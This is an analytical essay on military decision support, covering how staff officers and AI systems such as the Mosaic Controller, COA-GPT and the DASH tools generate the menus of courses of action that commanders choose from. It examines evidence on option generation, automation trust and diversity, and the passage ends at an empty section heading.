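# Who writes the menu: option generation and agenda control in military decision support

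## How courses of action reach a commander

Military decision support consists of the people, procedures and software that turn a mission into a handful of plans, from which the commander picks one. Its main product is the course of action (COA), a candidate plan for carrying out a mission, detailed enough to be compared with other candidates. In the US Army, staff officers write COAs. Defence researchers have also proposed software that writes them and tried it out in wargames.

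Before a commander sees any course of action (COA), the staff or the software has worked through a larger set. The option space contains every COA the force could carry out, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Generation turns part of that space into candidates, pruning discards most of them, and ordering ranks, labels and arranges the rest. The result is the menu, the few COAs presented to the commander.

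One view holds that most of the judgment in a military decision goes into generating, pruning and ordering the options, so a commander who picks from three options has decided less than the signature on the order suggests. If so, requiring a human to approve every plan protects less than it seems to. This view is harder to test than to state. This section begins with the ordinary staff process, in which officers drew up options for commanders long before software could.

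### From mission to decision in a US Army staff

The U.S. Army calls its procedure the military decision-making process. *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) divides it into seven steps: receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action (COA) development, COA analysis, COA comparison, COA approval, and the production of orders. The Army's 1997 manual *Staff Organization and Operations*, which later doctrine has replaced, lists the same steps in the same order.

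Suppose a brigade is ordered to secure a river crossing by dawn. In mission analysis, the staff works out what the order requires, what the enemy can do and what the terrain allows, and the commander issues planning guidance. This guidance is the commander's first large influence on the menu of options. An instruction to keep the bridge intact, or to accept risk in the north, rules out many kinds of plan before the staff starts drafting. The reference guide also places its example criteria for evaluating COAs in this step, before the staff develops the COAs themselves.

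In the six substeps of course of action (COA) development, the staff assesses the situation, generates options, arrays forces, refines the concept, assigns headquarters, and prepares a sketch and a written statement. For a river crossing, it might develop one COA that rushes the bridge and another that fords upstream. Only the second substep produces ideas. The other five help turn a rough idea into something a commander could order, which takes a lot of work per option, so a staff short of time will presumably develop few. Along the way, the staff drops ideas that fail doctrine's screening criteria.

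In COA analysis the staff war-games each remaining plan, playing it through against the enemy's likely reactions. The guide lists three methods (belt, avenue-in-depth and box), which divide the battlefield differently so that the staff can analyze it one part at a time. In COA comparison the staff sets the plans side by side, often in a decision matrix that scores each one against the evaluation criteria. Then the commander approves a COA and the staff turns it into an order.

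The guide devotes about thirty pages to developing and analysing COAs and about four to comparing and approving them. Page counts reflect how much explanation each step needs, so the ratio is not a reliable guide to how much each step influences the decision.

The U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process*, a handbook intended to correct bad trends the Army had observed in its training exercises, insists that the process works only if the commander is involved and the staff has mastered it. This emphasis suggests, though it does not prove, that commanders sometimes get involved late.

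Herbert Simon, an economist who studied how people and organisations decide with limited time and knowledge, gave a more general description in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), which split a decision into three phases. Intelligence, a word he borrowed from the military, is the search for situations that call for a decision. Design is inventing, developing and analysing possible courses of action. Choice is selecting one from those available.

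The Army's steps fit this scheme closely. Receipt of mission and mission analysis belong to intelligence, COA development and COA analysis to design, and COA comparison and COA approval to choice. The commander's pick is therefore only part of the third phase, because the staff does the comparing. Simon's division does not rank the phases by importance, and a commander's pick between two excellent but radically different plans could settle the battle. The division does separate selecting an option from making one, and that separation becomes very concrete once software takes over making the options.

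### Human command and machine control

In mosaic warfare, a concept from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, a machine does most of the design phase. Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) worked out the concept in *Mosaic Warfare*, a DARPA-sponsored study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington research institute.

Today's US military relies on a fairly small number of expensive units that each do many things. Clark and colleagues propose replacing some of them with a larger number of cheaper units that each do one or two things, such as a frigate and several unmanned surface vessels in place of three destroyers. Small units can combine in many ways, and recombine during an operation, which should make it hard for an enemy to work out what the force is about to do. But commanders and their staffs would struggle to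 manage so many units. Clark and colleagues therefore propose what they call human command and machine control, in which a person sets tasks and approves plans while software composes the plans and assigns the forces.

The commander forms an overall approach to the operation and enters the tasks through a computer interface, along with an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness. The control system identifies which units are in communication, and the commander chooses which of them to make available. The system then queries those units about their position, capabilities and condition, runs models of possible plans, and returns one or more courses of action (COAs). Each COA specifies the force package (the units assigned), tactics and movement for every task. The commander and any staff check the COAs against strategy and higher guidance, the commander selects one, and the orders go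 out.

Clark and colleagues give two reasons for letting software do the middle part. First, unlike a human staff, it could assess combinations of units and tactics exhaustively, including ones that no officer would normally consider. Some of these might have a lower chance of success on paper but do better in practice because the enemy would not expect them. Second, it could help junior officers who lose contact with their superiors and have no planning staff. Clark and colleagues expect these officers to make poor decisions or fall back on habits that an enemy can predict. For a lieutenant alone with a dozen drones, the choice may be between a menu written by software and no menu.

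The Hudson Institute is more optimistic in its summary of a study on command and control for mosaic warfare. It says mosaic forces would give US commanders more numerous and varied COAs while narrowing the enemy's, which it calls an optionality advantage. It contrasts this with planning that commits early to the COA most likely to succeed and so closes off later ones.

That case and the worry about menus can both be right. A force that can combine in ten thousand ways has a large option space, yet its commander may still be looking at three COAs. Those three might come from a far wider search than any staff could manage, which would be a real gain, but the commander would not have seen the search or the options discarded along the way.

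As Clark and colleagues describe the concept, commanders would at first scrutinise the system's recommendations and could revise the plans. If the tools performed well, commanders might grow more willing over time to accept their recommendations. Clark and colleagues set the outer limit at a system that decides what tasks need doing, writes its own task orders and approves its own plans. In human command and machine control, a person decides the tasks and approves the plans.

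### The CSBA wargames

Clark and colleagues tried the concept in three wargames set around 2035, each with a more capable opponent than the last. In the first, a US joint task force evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and supported its government against great-power-backed forces trying to overthrow it. In the second, the task force faced a regional power attacking neighbouring US allies, and had to rescue hostages, protect oil and gas facilities, and retrieve nuclear material. In the third, it had to degrade a complex of radars, air defences, aircraft and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya as part of a larger war across the Indian Ocean.

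Two US teams played, with forces of roughly equal total capability. The Traditional team had the force that current Pentagon plans would produce by then. It planned much as the US military does today, with commanders setting a strategy and planners building force packages and tactics by hand. The Mosaic team had a command cell and three planning cells. The command cell set the strategy, divided missions or regions among the planning cells, and assigned the large traditional ships and aircraft. Each planning cell received a computer simulation of the control system and a third of the Mosaic units.

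The enemy followed a script instead of being played by a live team, and the umpires judged whether the script should change in response to the US teams' actions. Each game had three phases. Within a phase, the teams took turns at their own pace, and each turn covered two to six hours of game time.

A planning cell began its turn by typing task orders, which specified each task's nature, location, timing, priority and acceptable risk. The control system then went through the tasks in order of priority and ran something like an auction for each one. Each available unit's "bid" was a score for how well it could complete the task within the limits of the order. Clark and colleagues compare this to a ride-sharing app that gives the ride to the driver with a suitable car who can arrive soonest. The winning units, together with their tactics and command links, made up a course of action, and the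 system returned three courses of action for the cell to choose from.

All three had to carry out every task the commander had ordered for that turn. So a plan that did two tasks well and dropped the third, however sensible, could not appear on the menu unless the commander first withdrew the third task. The priority rule probably limited the menu too. If the top task is assigned the best units first, a plan that weakens it slightly to rescue the second may never appear.

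The designers gave teams a figure of merit for comparing the three COAs quickly. This unitless number combined the force's effectiveness against the enemy with how well the package met the commander's criteria. Clark and colleagues concede that it was not a true measure of capability, but teams focused on it anyway when choosing a COA.

A team that rejected all three COAs could not write its own plan. It had to change its task orders and run the system again, which is close to what students of agenda control call a closed rule. The stated reason was that a commander with a free hand might slide back into predictable doctrinal or habitual planning. This is consistent with the theory, in which a mosaic force is supposed to benefit from being hard to predict. But the game therefore assumed an answer to one of the questions an observer might most want it to test: whether a commander with the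 same forces and software would have improved the plan by editing it.

The players could still vary the estimate of enemy strength, the relative priority of tasks, the preference for manned or unmanned units, and the amount of reconnaissance in a package. By changing these and watching the COAs change, teams gained some understanding of how the system produced them, and Clark and colleagues think this reinforced the teams' trust.

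Players quickly came to trust the control system and accept most of the courses of action it produced, but they were less comfortable with unusual ones. They would consider novel force packages but often questioned their usefulness and did not always approve them. Some players asked for explanations that the simplified system could not give. Clark and colleagues expect that better explanations would make commanders less inclined to break up the packages and reallocate the forces. Breaking up a package would mean amending the plan, but the rules of the game let commanders amend only the order.

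#### The preliminary account of 2019

The same three authors published an earlier account, *Mosaic wargame series* (OR/MS Today, 2019), while the series was still running. It describes its findings as preliminary and includes some details that do not appear in the 2020 chapter on the wargames, so the two accounts are best treated separately.

The 2019 article describes the control system, called the Controller, as a heuristic with some properties of an AI rather than a true AI. It was designed to take a small number of inputs and returned what the article calls a "menu" of COAs. Its designers first tried to set the problem up as a formal optimisation, assigning units subject to many constraints, but quickly gave up. Instead, the Controller scored each unit by how far its presence furthered the commander's stated preferences. It then searched for good combinations "genetically", which presumably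 means by a genetic algorithm, a method that repeatedly mixes and alters candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. The problem was formulated so that the Controller would always return a feasible solution. This is convenient in a game, but it also meant that users never saw an empty menu, which could have served as a warning.

The figure of merit rested on Lanchester's model, a set of equations for how two opposing forces wear each other down. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) cites South African researchers who note that wargames often use Lanchester's theories but seriously doubt that they apply to real battles. A rough figure does little harm in a game designed to find out what people want from a controller, but in the field it would influence which plan commanders chose.

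Before the first event, the designers drew up contingency plans in case the players revolted against the whole construct. They were greatly surprised when the teams readily accepted the Controller's recommendations and some players credited it with features and qualities the designers knew it lacked.

The designers wanted to reward quick decisions, so they reduced a unit's effectiveness according to how long its team took to choose a course of action. Most choices were fast, but in some cases the penalty reached 40 percent, and in a few the delay caused a larger and better force to lose.

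As a rough calculation, if effectiveness simply multiplies, a commander whose force has fallen to 60 percent effectiveness through delay needs a plan about 1.67 times as good (1 divided by 0.6) to match the one available at once. Reconsidering rarely improves a plan that much. Quick acceptance could therefore reflect trust or a sensible reading of the scoring. The rerun rule comes from the 2020 report and the time penalty from the 2019 article, so it is unclear whether any team faced both at once. If one did, it could reject the menu but would be penalized for the delay. Even without a formal penalty, Clark and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs could reduce the speed that the concept is meant to provide.

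#### What the games can support

The Mosaic teams did well on the games' own measures. In the third wargame, only they achieved their objectives, and they did so after two of the three phases. They lost more units than the Traditional team, but mostly small and unmanned ones, and the total cost of their losses was less than a third of the other side's. They also planned faster and more consistently. Players regarded the system's COAs as "85 percent solutions" and spent their effort refining them, while the Traditional team built its plans from scratch and once took so long over its fifth turn that it had no time to plan a sixth.

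It is hard to say how much of this was due to the menu, because the Mosaic team had different forces, different software and more people all at once. Clark and colleagues note that a larger team may have been able to consider more tasks, although a smaller one may have needed less time to agree. They also suggest that the Traditional team might have planned faster with its own modelling tool. A third team with Mosaic forces, the same software and permission to edit its output would have provided much better evidence of where the judgment lay.

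Clark and colleagues give other serious caveats. The control system was a simplified proxy that lacked the modelling and simulation of a real one, and its descriptions of the units were extremely basic. They blame these simplifications for the players' tendency to accept force packages without much question or analysis. If they are right, the players had too little information to examine, and might question the packages more if a richer system proposed them. The games also assumed that engineers had solved the problems of logistics, communications, machine control and autonomy. Because there was no live enemy, the games could not show that the complexity of a mosaic force confuses an enemy.

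### The argument in four premises

The wargames are weak evidence about combat and rather good material for thinking about menus. The claim that menu-writing carries most of the judgment in a decision rests on four premises:

1. A commander can choose only what is on the menu.
2. Filling, pruning and ordering the menu takes judgments of fact and value.
3. Those steps settle more than the final pick does.
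4. Omissions are hard for the commander to detect or repair.

The four are not equally well supported, but if all of them hold, whoever or whatever wrote the menu has exercised most of the judgment, and the commander cannot take it back by reviewing the options at the end.

Premise 1 is true by definition if "choose" just means "pick from the menu", and it then proves very little. It makes a substantive claim only where the commander cannot add options or amend the ones offered. In the 2020 account of the wargames, a rule prevented both. In the concept behind the games, commanders could revise the plans, so the premise is weaker there. In both the account and the concept, the commander writes the task orders and can change them to get a different menu. The premise is best read as a claim about one menu at one moment, and its force depends on how hard it is to get another.

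Premise 2 is the hardest to deny. Planning involves questions of fact, such as how strong the enemy is and what each unit can do, and questions of value, such as how much loss to accept, which task matters most and whether to risk crews or machines. In the wargames the commanders answered many of the value questions themselves, which is a point in the concept's favour. The designers answered the rest when they chose which questions to include in the interface and how the figure of merit would combine the answers. If the interface had no field for a concern, commanders could get it into the plan only indirectly, if at all.

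Gallitelli's main historical example shows how much such a decision can matter. In Vietnam, the Pentagon under Robert McNamara measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units inflated their counts, and the measure did not capture the enemy's determination to go on fighting. According to a later study that Gallitelli cites, only 2 percent of American commanders thought it an effective measure. A planning system that scored its COAs the same way would have repeated the mistake in every option it presented. The judgments of fact are also open to outside interference. The Hudson Institute warns that an adversary could use feints and probes to mislead a learning algorithm about which COAs succeed, which would give the enemy some influence over the options a commander sees.

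Counting the options eliminated at each stage gives only weak support for the comparison in premise 3. Ten units that can each go to any one of three tasks give 59,049 possible assignments (3 multiplied by itself ten times), so cutting these to three eliminates far more options than choosing one of the three. But most of those assignments are useless or nearly identical to one another, and any competent planner would reject them without dispute. A better test would compare how much the outcome changes under a different menu with how much it changes under a different pick from the same menu. The wargame results that Clark and colleagues present cover complexity, simultaneous actions, planning time, overmatch and losses. They do not measure how far apart the three COAs on a menu were, so on this evidence premise 3 is plausible but untested.

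The games give some indirect support to premise 4. The cells received three COAs to choose from, which did not include the combinations the search had rejected. A player who thinks the Controller has abilities it lacks will probably also assume that it has evaluated possibilities it has not. To recover a missing option, a commander must suspect that one is missing, guess which input would bring it back, and spend time on another run.

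Players did, however, learn how the system behaved by changing their inputs, and after enough turns commanders may come to know a machine's blind spots as they would a staff's. This helps only with options that some input can recover, because no number of reruns will produce a tactic the software cannot represent. The designers had made the adjudication deterministic so that they could rerun turns after the game and examine alternative paths, which no cell could do while it was deciding.

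## Generating options

Generation is the main part of Simon's design phase, in which a staff draws up a list of candidate COAs for somebody to decide on. If the staff could have drawn up many different lists, it has already made a choice by drawing up this one. Simon's work on bounded rationality, or choice by people with limited time, knowledge and attention, explains how people make that choice.

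### Searching for alternatives

Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes the classical economic model of choice, which requires a decision maker to know every available alternative, to know or be able to work out what each would lead to, and to compare the results on one consistent scale. Nobody planning a river crossing can meet these requirements. People who start without a list of alternatives have to search for them, so a theory of how they choose must also explain how they search.

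In an earlier paper Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), separated all the alternatives open to a decision maker from the smaller set that he or she "considers". Call the option space A, the generated candidates C and the menu M, where M is part of C and C is part of A. If every COA had a score for how well it would turn out, then

best score in M ≤ best score in C ≤ best score in A

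and a commander who picks flawlessly still gets no more than the best score in M.

The gap between the plan a commander picks and the best possible plan has three parts, which come from generating options, pruning them and picking one. Suppose the best possible plan scores 100, the best one the staff thought of scores 80, the best one on the menu scores 78, and the commander picks one that scores 75. Generation then loses 20 points, pruning 2 and the pick 3. The pick could easily lose the most instead. If the menu holds a 78 and a 30 and the commander takes the 30, the pick loses 48. Because these scores are invented, finding out which step matters most would take a test that measures the loss at each one. The loss from generation is the hardest to measure, because nobody can score a plan that nobody has thought of.

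Searching takes time, so a searcher needs a rule for stopping. In theory, the searcher should stop when the likely gain from looking further no longer justifies the time and effort. Simon's 1955 paper works this out for a house seller who must accept or refuse each day's best offer before seeing the next. The seller should accept any offer above the price they can expect to get by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives each day and is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. With one more offer to come, the seller can expect 50 by waiting, so they should accept anything above 50. With two to come, the seller would take the first if it beat 50, and such offers average 75. Otherwise they would wait for the second, which averages 50. The two cases are equally likely, so the seller can expect 62.5 by waiting. With three to come they can expect about 69.5, so a seller with more time left should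 hold out for a higher price.

Unlike the seller, a planning staff can return to a rough plan it set aside earlier. But calculating when to stop requires knowing the odds of every future offer, and a staff facing an unfamiliar enemy cannot estimate how good its next idea is likely to be.

Simon's alternative was satisficing, in which the searcher sets an aspiration, a level that would be good enough, and takes the first option that reaches it. The result then depends heavily on the order in which options come to mind. Suppose a staff's aspiration is 70, and plans worth 55, 72 and 90 would occur to it in that order. It stops at 72 and never considers the plan worth 90. Simon admitted that no theory could predict that order in cases like a chess player's moves. When good options are hard to find, people lower their aspirations or widen the search, and more persistent people rely more on widening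 it.

US Army procedure slightly reduces the tendency to settle for the first acceptable idea. It requires a staff to present several distinct courses of action (COAs), but the staff can still stop once it has three acceptable ones.

Which ideas come up first depends partly on who is searching. Simon recalled in his lecture that he and a colleague, Dearborn, gave executives the same business case to read. Sales and accounting executives mostly saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organisation. An artillery officer and an engineer looking at the same river would probably think of different crossings first.

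Faster computers ease the limits on search without removing them. Simon noted that a decision maker can settle for the best solution to a simplified world or a good enough solution to a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general. Most software for generating COAs takes the first approach and can search its simplified world very thoroughly, so an evaluation of such software should focus on what the simplification left out.

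### Assigning units to tasks

The most direct method has software match a list of units to a list of tasks, as the control system in the CSBA wargames did. Section 1's example of ten units and three tasks gave 59,049 assignments. Adding a fourth entry, "hold in reserve", raises the number to 1,048,576 (4 multiplied by itself ten times). This makes the options richer, because keeping a reserve is a real military choice. But the tasks are inputs, so the software only produces ways of carrying them out. It won't produce a plan that involves challenging the second task as a mistake or asking for a different objective.

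*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a more ambitious South Korean design that automates the planning process from end to end. A language model extracts the specified tasks from the higher headquarters' written order. Other software maps the terrain and estimates where the enemy is. The system then generates friendly COAs, plays them against the most likely enemy COA in a simulated wargame, and recommends one.

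The language model would also derive the implied tasks, which the order does not state and a commander must work out. In Park and colleagues' example, an order to secure an objective implies securing the route that leads to it. This moves some judgment about what the problem is into the software before it has generated any courses of action. They recognise the danger and say that mission analysis demands more precision than any other stage, since an error there is likely to produce flawed courses of action.

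Park and colleagues also claim that, given data on routes, enemy dispositions and friendly forces, current AI can generate "all possible" courses of action. This can be true only within the system's own description of the situation. Their design sensibly keeps units inside their assigned zones, because a simulation that mixed companies freely would not resemble real combat. The system therefore cannot generate a plan that uses a neighbouring battalion's road, which a human staff could arrange, if awkwardly, by asking that battalion. They also leave out strategy because it involves diplomacy and politics, so the system cannot generate the option of delaying while talks continue.

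### Simulation and reinforcement learning

A second approach tests plans in a simulator and keeps those that score well. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025), for instance, describes a Swedish planner that produces and evaluates thousands of alternatives for a battalion. In reinforcement learning, software plays the simulated battle repeatedly and shifts its behaviour towards actions that earn reward.

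Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to Operation TigerClaw, a scenario in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II in which a task force must attack across a river and seize an objective on the far side. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, report that the best earlier reinforcement-learning method needed 112,000 simulated battles to reach its peak performance. That method also started from a human demonstration and would need retraining for new conditions, such as a different map or enemy force.

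In this scenario the software earns 10 points for each unit that advances over a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit it destroys. It loses 10 for each unit that retreats over a bridge it has crossed and 10 for each friendly unit lost. These values reflect military judgments. Trading one friendly unit for one enemy unit nets zero points, a trade that many commanders would refuse and a few might accept. Crossing a bridge and then falling back to draw the enemy onto prepared guns also nets zero, unless the ambush destroys enough enemy units to raise the score. The software can carry out that plan, but the scoring discourages it. The score omits civilian deaths and remaining fuel, so two plans that differ only in those respects score the same.

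The simulated enemy also limits what the software can learn. In TigerClaw, the defenders move to fixed positions at the crossings and fire when the attackers come within range. They form no beliefs and so cannot be fooled, which means a feint has little value and the software is unlikely to discover one.

Other designs deliberately narrow the options. *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods* (Harradon, Golan et al., 2024) combines reinforcement learning with a language built to describe actions and observations, which reduces an enormous range of possible moves to a compact set. The method is meant to help planners consider more and better plans, and it may well do so, since most raw combinations of moves are useless. But the people who design the language also decide what kinds of plan the software can produce.

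### COA-GPT and language models

Although language models can write about anything, many of these limits still apply when their text has to drive a simulator, as COA-GPT, from the Army Research Laboratory, shows.

Goecks and Waytowich built the first version on OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, and for some experiments used a version that also takes images. They gave the model written instructions, short excerpts from doctrine listing forms of manoeuvre and types of attack and defence, and a template for its answers. They did not retrain it. The user supplies the mission, the terrain, and the type and position of every unit on both sides. The model returns a plan with a name, a short explanation and a command for each friendly unit. The user can ask for changes in ordinary English.

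The model can give a unit only two commands: attack-move to a map coordinate, fighting whatever it meets on the way, or engage a particular enemy unit. Every friendly unit must receive one of these, and in the tests each unit followed its command until the battle ended. A plan could imitate a reserve by ordering a unit to attack-move to its current position. But commands have no field for time or conditions, so a plan cannot order the tanks to cross only after the aircraft have destroyed the artillery. The doctrine excerpts give the model terms for far more than it can order.

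The mission text narrows the options further by requiring the force to cross by multiple bridges, destroy all hostile forces and then seize the objective. A plan to send the whole force over one bridge, or to slip past the defenders and take the objective directly, would contradict the mission. The model could presumably write in its explanation that the mission looks unwise, but nothing in the instructions prompts it to, and the simulator would execute the commands regardless.

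Goecks and Waytowich tested the system by generating five COAs for each version and running each one ten times. The text-only version with no human feedback scored higher on average than the reinforcement-learning methods. Human feedback improved the score, and the best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's average. COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this may be because it gave each unit a single command at the start, while the human and the reinforcement-learning methods could keep giving orders throughout.

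The feedback consisted of two fixed instructions. The first told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft. The second told it to send the scout alone to a named bridge and split the remaining ground forces into two groups to advance on the enemy artillery. These instructions amounted to most of a plan. Successive rounds raised the average score and reduced its spread, so the test partly measured a person generating an option and the model filling in the coordinates. Accepting such feedback is a real advantage over a system that lets the commander change only the tasks, but it also makes it harder to credit the software with the best results.

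Goecks and Waytowich describe a system that offers the user a choice of several courses of action (COAs), but their experiments provide little evidence about menus. The template requires each COA to differ significantly from the others, but the tests used a prompt for a single COA, so there were no others to compare it with. Goecks and Waytowich mention adapting their method to present multiple COAs as future work.

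COA-GPT has since become a research platform. In July 2026 the Army included it in Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California. According to an Army article on DVIDS, the US military's media distribution service, leaders at several levels can now show the system what they want by drawing on a shared map, and researchers can swap components without rebuilding it. The project aims partly to reduce miscommunication between soldiers and machines, and a drawing may convey intent better than a paragraph. The article gives no performance figures. It lists the effect of generative AI on the traditional responsibilities of planning staffs as a subject for future study.

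Other US programmes have moved closer to use in working headquarters. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists several, including Thunderforge, a platform from Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft that the Indo-Pacific and European commands have piloted for wargaming and COA generation.

### The DASH experiments

The best-known figures comparing machine and human planners come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments in Las Vegas. Two of the 2025 experiments are directly relevant to option generation.

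DASH 2, in the summer of 2025, was limited to choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Six companies and one Air Force team watched human crews work, then had two weeks to build tools to help them. The organisers compared crews working alone with crews using the tools. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's own account, reports that the machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and 30 times as many options as the human-only teams. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Henley describes their accuracy as on par with people's.

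Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was less enthusiastic. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he says the machine produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while humans produced three in about 16 minutes, but that the machine's "weren't necessarily completely viable". He told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that a tool might, for example, propose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks.

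Ten is only about 3.3 times as many as three, not 30 times, so the official figure and Claude's probably count different things. The two verdicts on quality can both be true, because a tool may match human accuracy and still produce many bad plans if humans do too.

Henley also mentions that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. If each COA independently had a 70 percent chance of being valid, a menu of three would contain at least one invalid plan about two times in three (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66). But real errors are unlikely to be independent. A tool that doesn't account for cloud will get every infrared option wrong on a cloudy day, so the commander could face three bad plans with no sound one for comparison.

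The task in DASH 3, in September 2025, was to produce whole courses of action (COAs). Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems that included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that AI systems generated COAs in under a minute, while the human teams typically took about 19 minutes, and that 97 percent of the best tool's COAs were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human teams' COAs.

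The gap is large, but the test was hard on the human operators. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that the organisers deliberately took operators outside their normal training, gave them an hour to solve multi-domain problems, and kept them under stress. Most had little experience outside air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no background in electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material beforehand, but the operators often forgot or misremembered it under pressure.

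The tools were new to the problems as well, and remembering 20 pages under pressure is a real advantage in war. But the company behind the 97 percent tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use, while the operators worked from the raw documents. A human team with a clerk to prepare its documents would probably have scored above 48 percent, though nobody can say by how much.

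It also compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. Weather was the factor in Claude's example from DASH 2, but in DASH 3 it appeared only on cards that organisers used to announce effects such as a closed airfield. Ohlund acknowledged that weather was not a primary focus. A tool can therefore score 97 percent in such a test and still recommend the infrared weapon in cloudy weather.

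Ohlund cautioned that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the programme's model for reaching an executable plan. The best tool produced acceptable plans far faster and more reliably than the people did on these problems and under these conditions. That is useful evidence for giving planners such tools, but weaker evidence about how the tools would compare with an experienced joint staff.

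### What "viable" does not measure

A plan counts as viable if it meets a minimum standard, however far it exceeds that standard. A 97 percent viability rate is therefore compatible with either a menu of uniformly mediocre plans or an excellent menu.

The published results also don't report how different the plans were, a more important omission for a commander. Ohlund gave the example of a bomber that could attack from several directions, each with its own risks and need for refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance. Choosing between those could be a serious decision, but 300 solutions to one problem could also be 300 small variations on a single idea. In the ten-unit example, every assignment has 20 others that differ from it only in one unit's task. Software that returns its three highest-scoring plans can easily return three that are nearly identical.

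Researchers could measure this by sorting plans into types and computing an effective number of types, the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of plans of type i. If every type is equally common, N is simply the number of types. Suppose a machine returns ten COAs, eight of them frontal attacks, one a flank attack and one an infiltration. N comes to about 1.9, so the ten plans offer about as much variety as two equally common types. A human staff that brings one plan of each type scores 3. Much depends on how the researcher draws the types, since a commander might care more about timing or risk than about the form of manoeuvre. Even a rough count would say more about the choice on offer than the total number of COAs does.

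Goecks and Waytowich inferred the diversity of COA-GPT's plans from the spread in its results, because StarCraft II is mostly deterministic. But scores are a poor measure of how much plans differ, since two very different attacks can earn the same total and a small change to one attack can make it fail.

### Human shortfalls in option generation

One objection is that people are also bad at generating options. Psychologists call this task act generation, and Gettys, Pliske and colleagues (1987) studied it in *An evaluation of human act generation performance*. *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, a report from the same line of research, summarizes earlier experiments in which college students faced realistic decision problems. The students rarely thought of all the actions worth considering, a result that several studies replicated. Substantial cash incentives improved neither the number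 nor the quality of their ideas, which suggests that lack of motivation was not the main problem.

Trained planners working together may well do better than college students. Still, the 48 percent figure from DASH 3 is a reason not to compare machines with an ideal staff. A commander is better off with three workable plans from a machine, even if they are all alike, than with one workable plan and one unworkable plan from a tired human team.

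People who are poor at generating options may also be poor at noticing which ones are missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied fault trees, diagrams that list the ways in which a system can fail. When the researchers left out major branches, people largely failed to appreciate how much was missing. If the same is true of plans, that is a reason to have machines generate options, but also a reason to doubt that people will catch what the machines omit. An officer who would not have thought of the upstream ford would also be unlikely to notice that the software had left it out.

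Simon offers a small piece of contrary evidence. He gave students and friends a decision problem with a fixed set of alternatives, one of which promised either a very large profit or ruin at odds nobody could calculate. They were extremely reluctant to stay within the set and tried to invent safer alternatives. This was, as he said, "crude empiricism", but it suggests that people reach beyond a menu when they can see that every option on it is unpleasant. A menu that looks reasonable is a harder case, because nothing on it prompts people to look further.

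### Sameness across runs and models

When a human staff runs short of ideas, another staff with different experience may supply some. The equivalent for language models would be to run the model again or ask a different one, but recent research gives some reason to doubt that this adds as much variety as it seems to.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave language models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the similarity between answers on a scale where 1 means identical and values near 0 mean unrelated. In 79 percent of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, even with settings that encourage variety. Answers from different models had average similarities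 between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company produced the same sentence word for word when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) suggests that a likely cause is companies training their models on overlapping web text, with similar objectives and refinement methods.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) argues that these figures prove less than they appear to. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they look alike even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that did express different ideas, between 20 and 32 percent still exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so shared topic and format do not explain all of the similarity. But that study had no human comparison, so it cannot show whether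 models repeat themselves more than people do, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave that question open.

The study's own data suggest a more precise description. Fifteen models gave 750 answers when asked for metaphors about time, and another model labeled what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers, followed by a long tail of less common images such as a sculptor or a pickpocket. Much of that tail came from answers that offered several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, the river's share was 85.1 percent.

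None of these requests concerned military planning, and the findings apply to tools like COA-GPT rather than to software that searches assignments or simulated battles. A language model working from a detailed map and a list of units might vary its answers more or less than one writing metaphors. But if a planning model produced one idea as often as the river appeared in those single-metaphor answers, and each draw were independent, three draws would all give that idea about 62 percent of the time (0.851³). Ten draws would include at least one different idea about 80 percent of the time.

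Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt, which is easy and needs no retraining, reliably increased the measured variety. In a planning tool, the prompt might ask for several COAs together and require them to differ, as COA-GPT's template already does. A language model may well be able to produce the unusual plan, but if there are ten candidates and the menu has room for three, the commander sees that plan only if it is one of the three selected.

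## Pruning options

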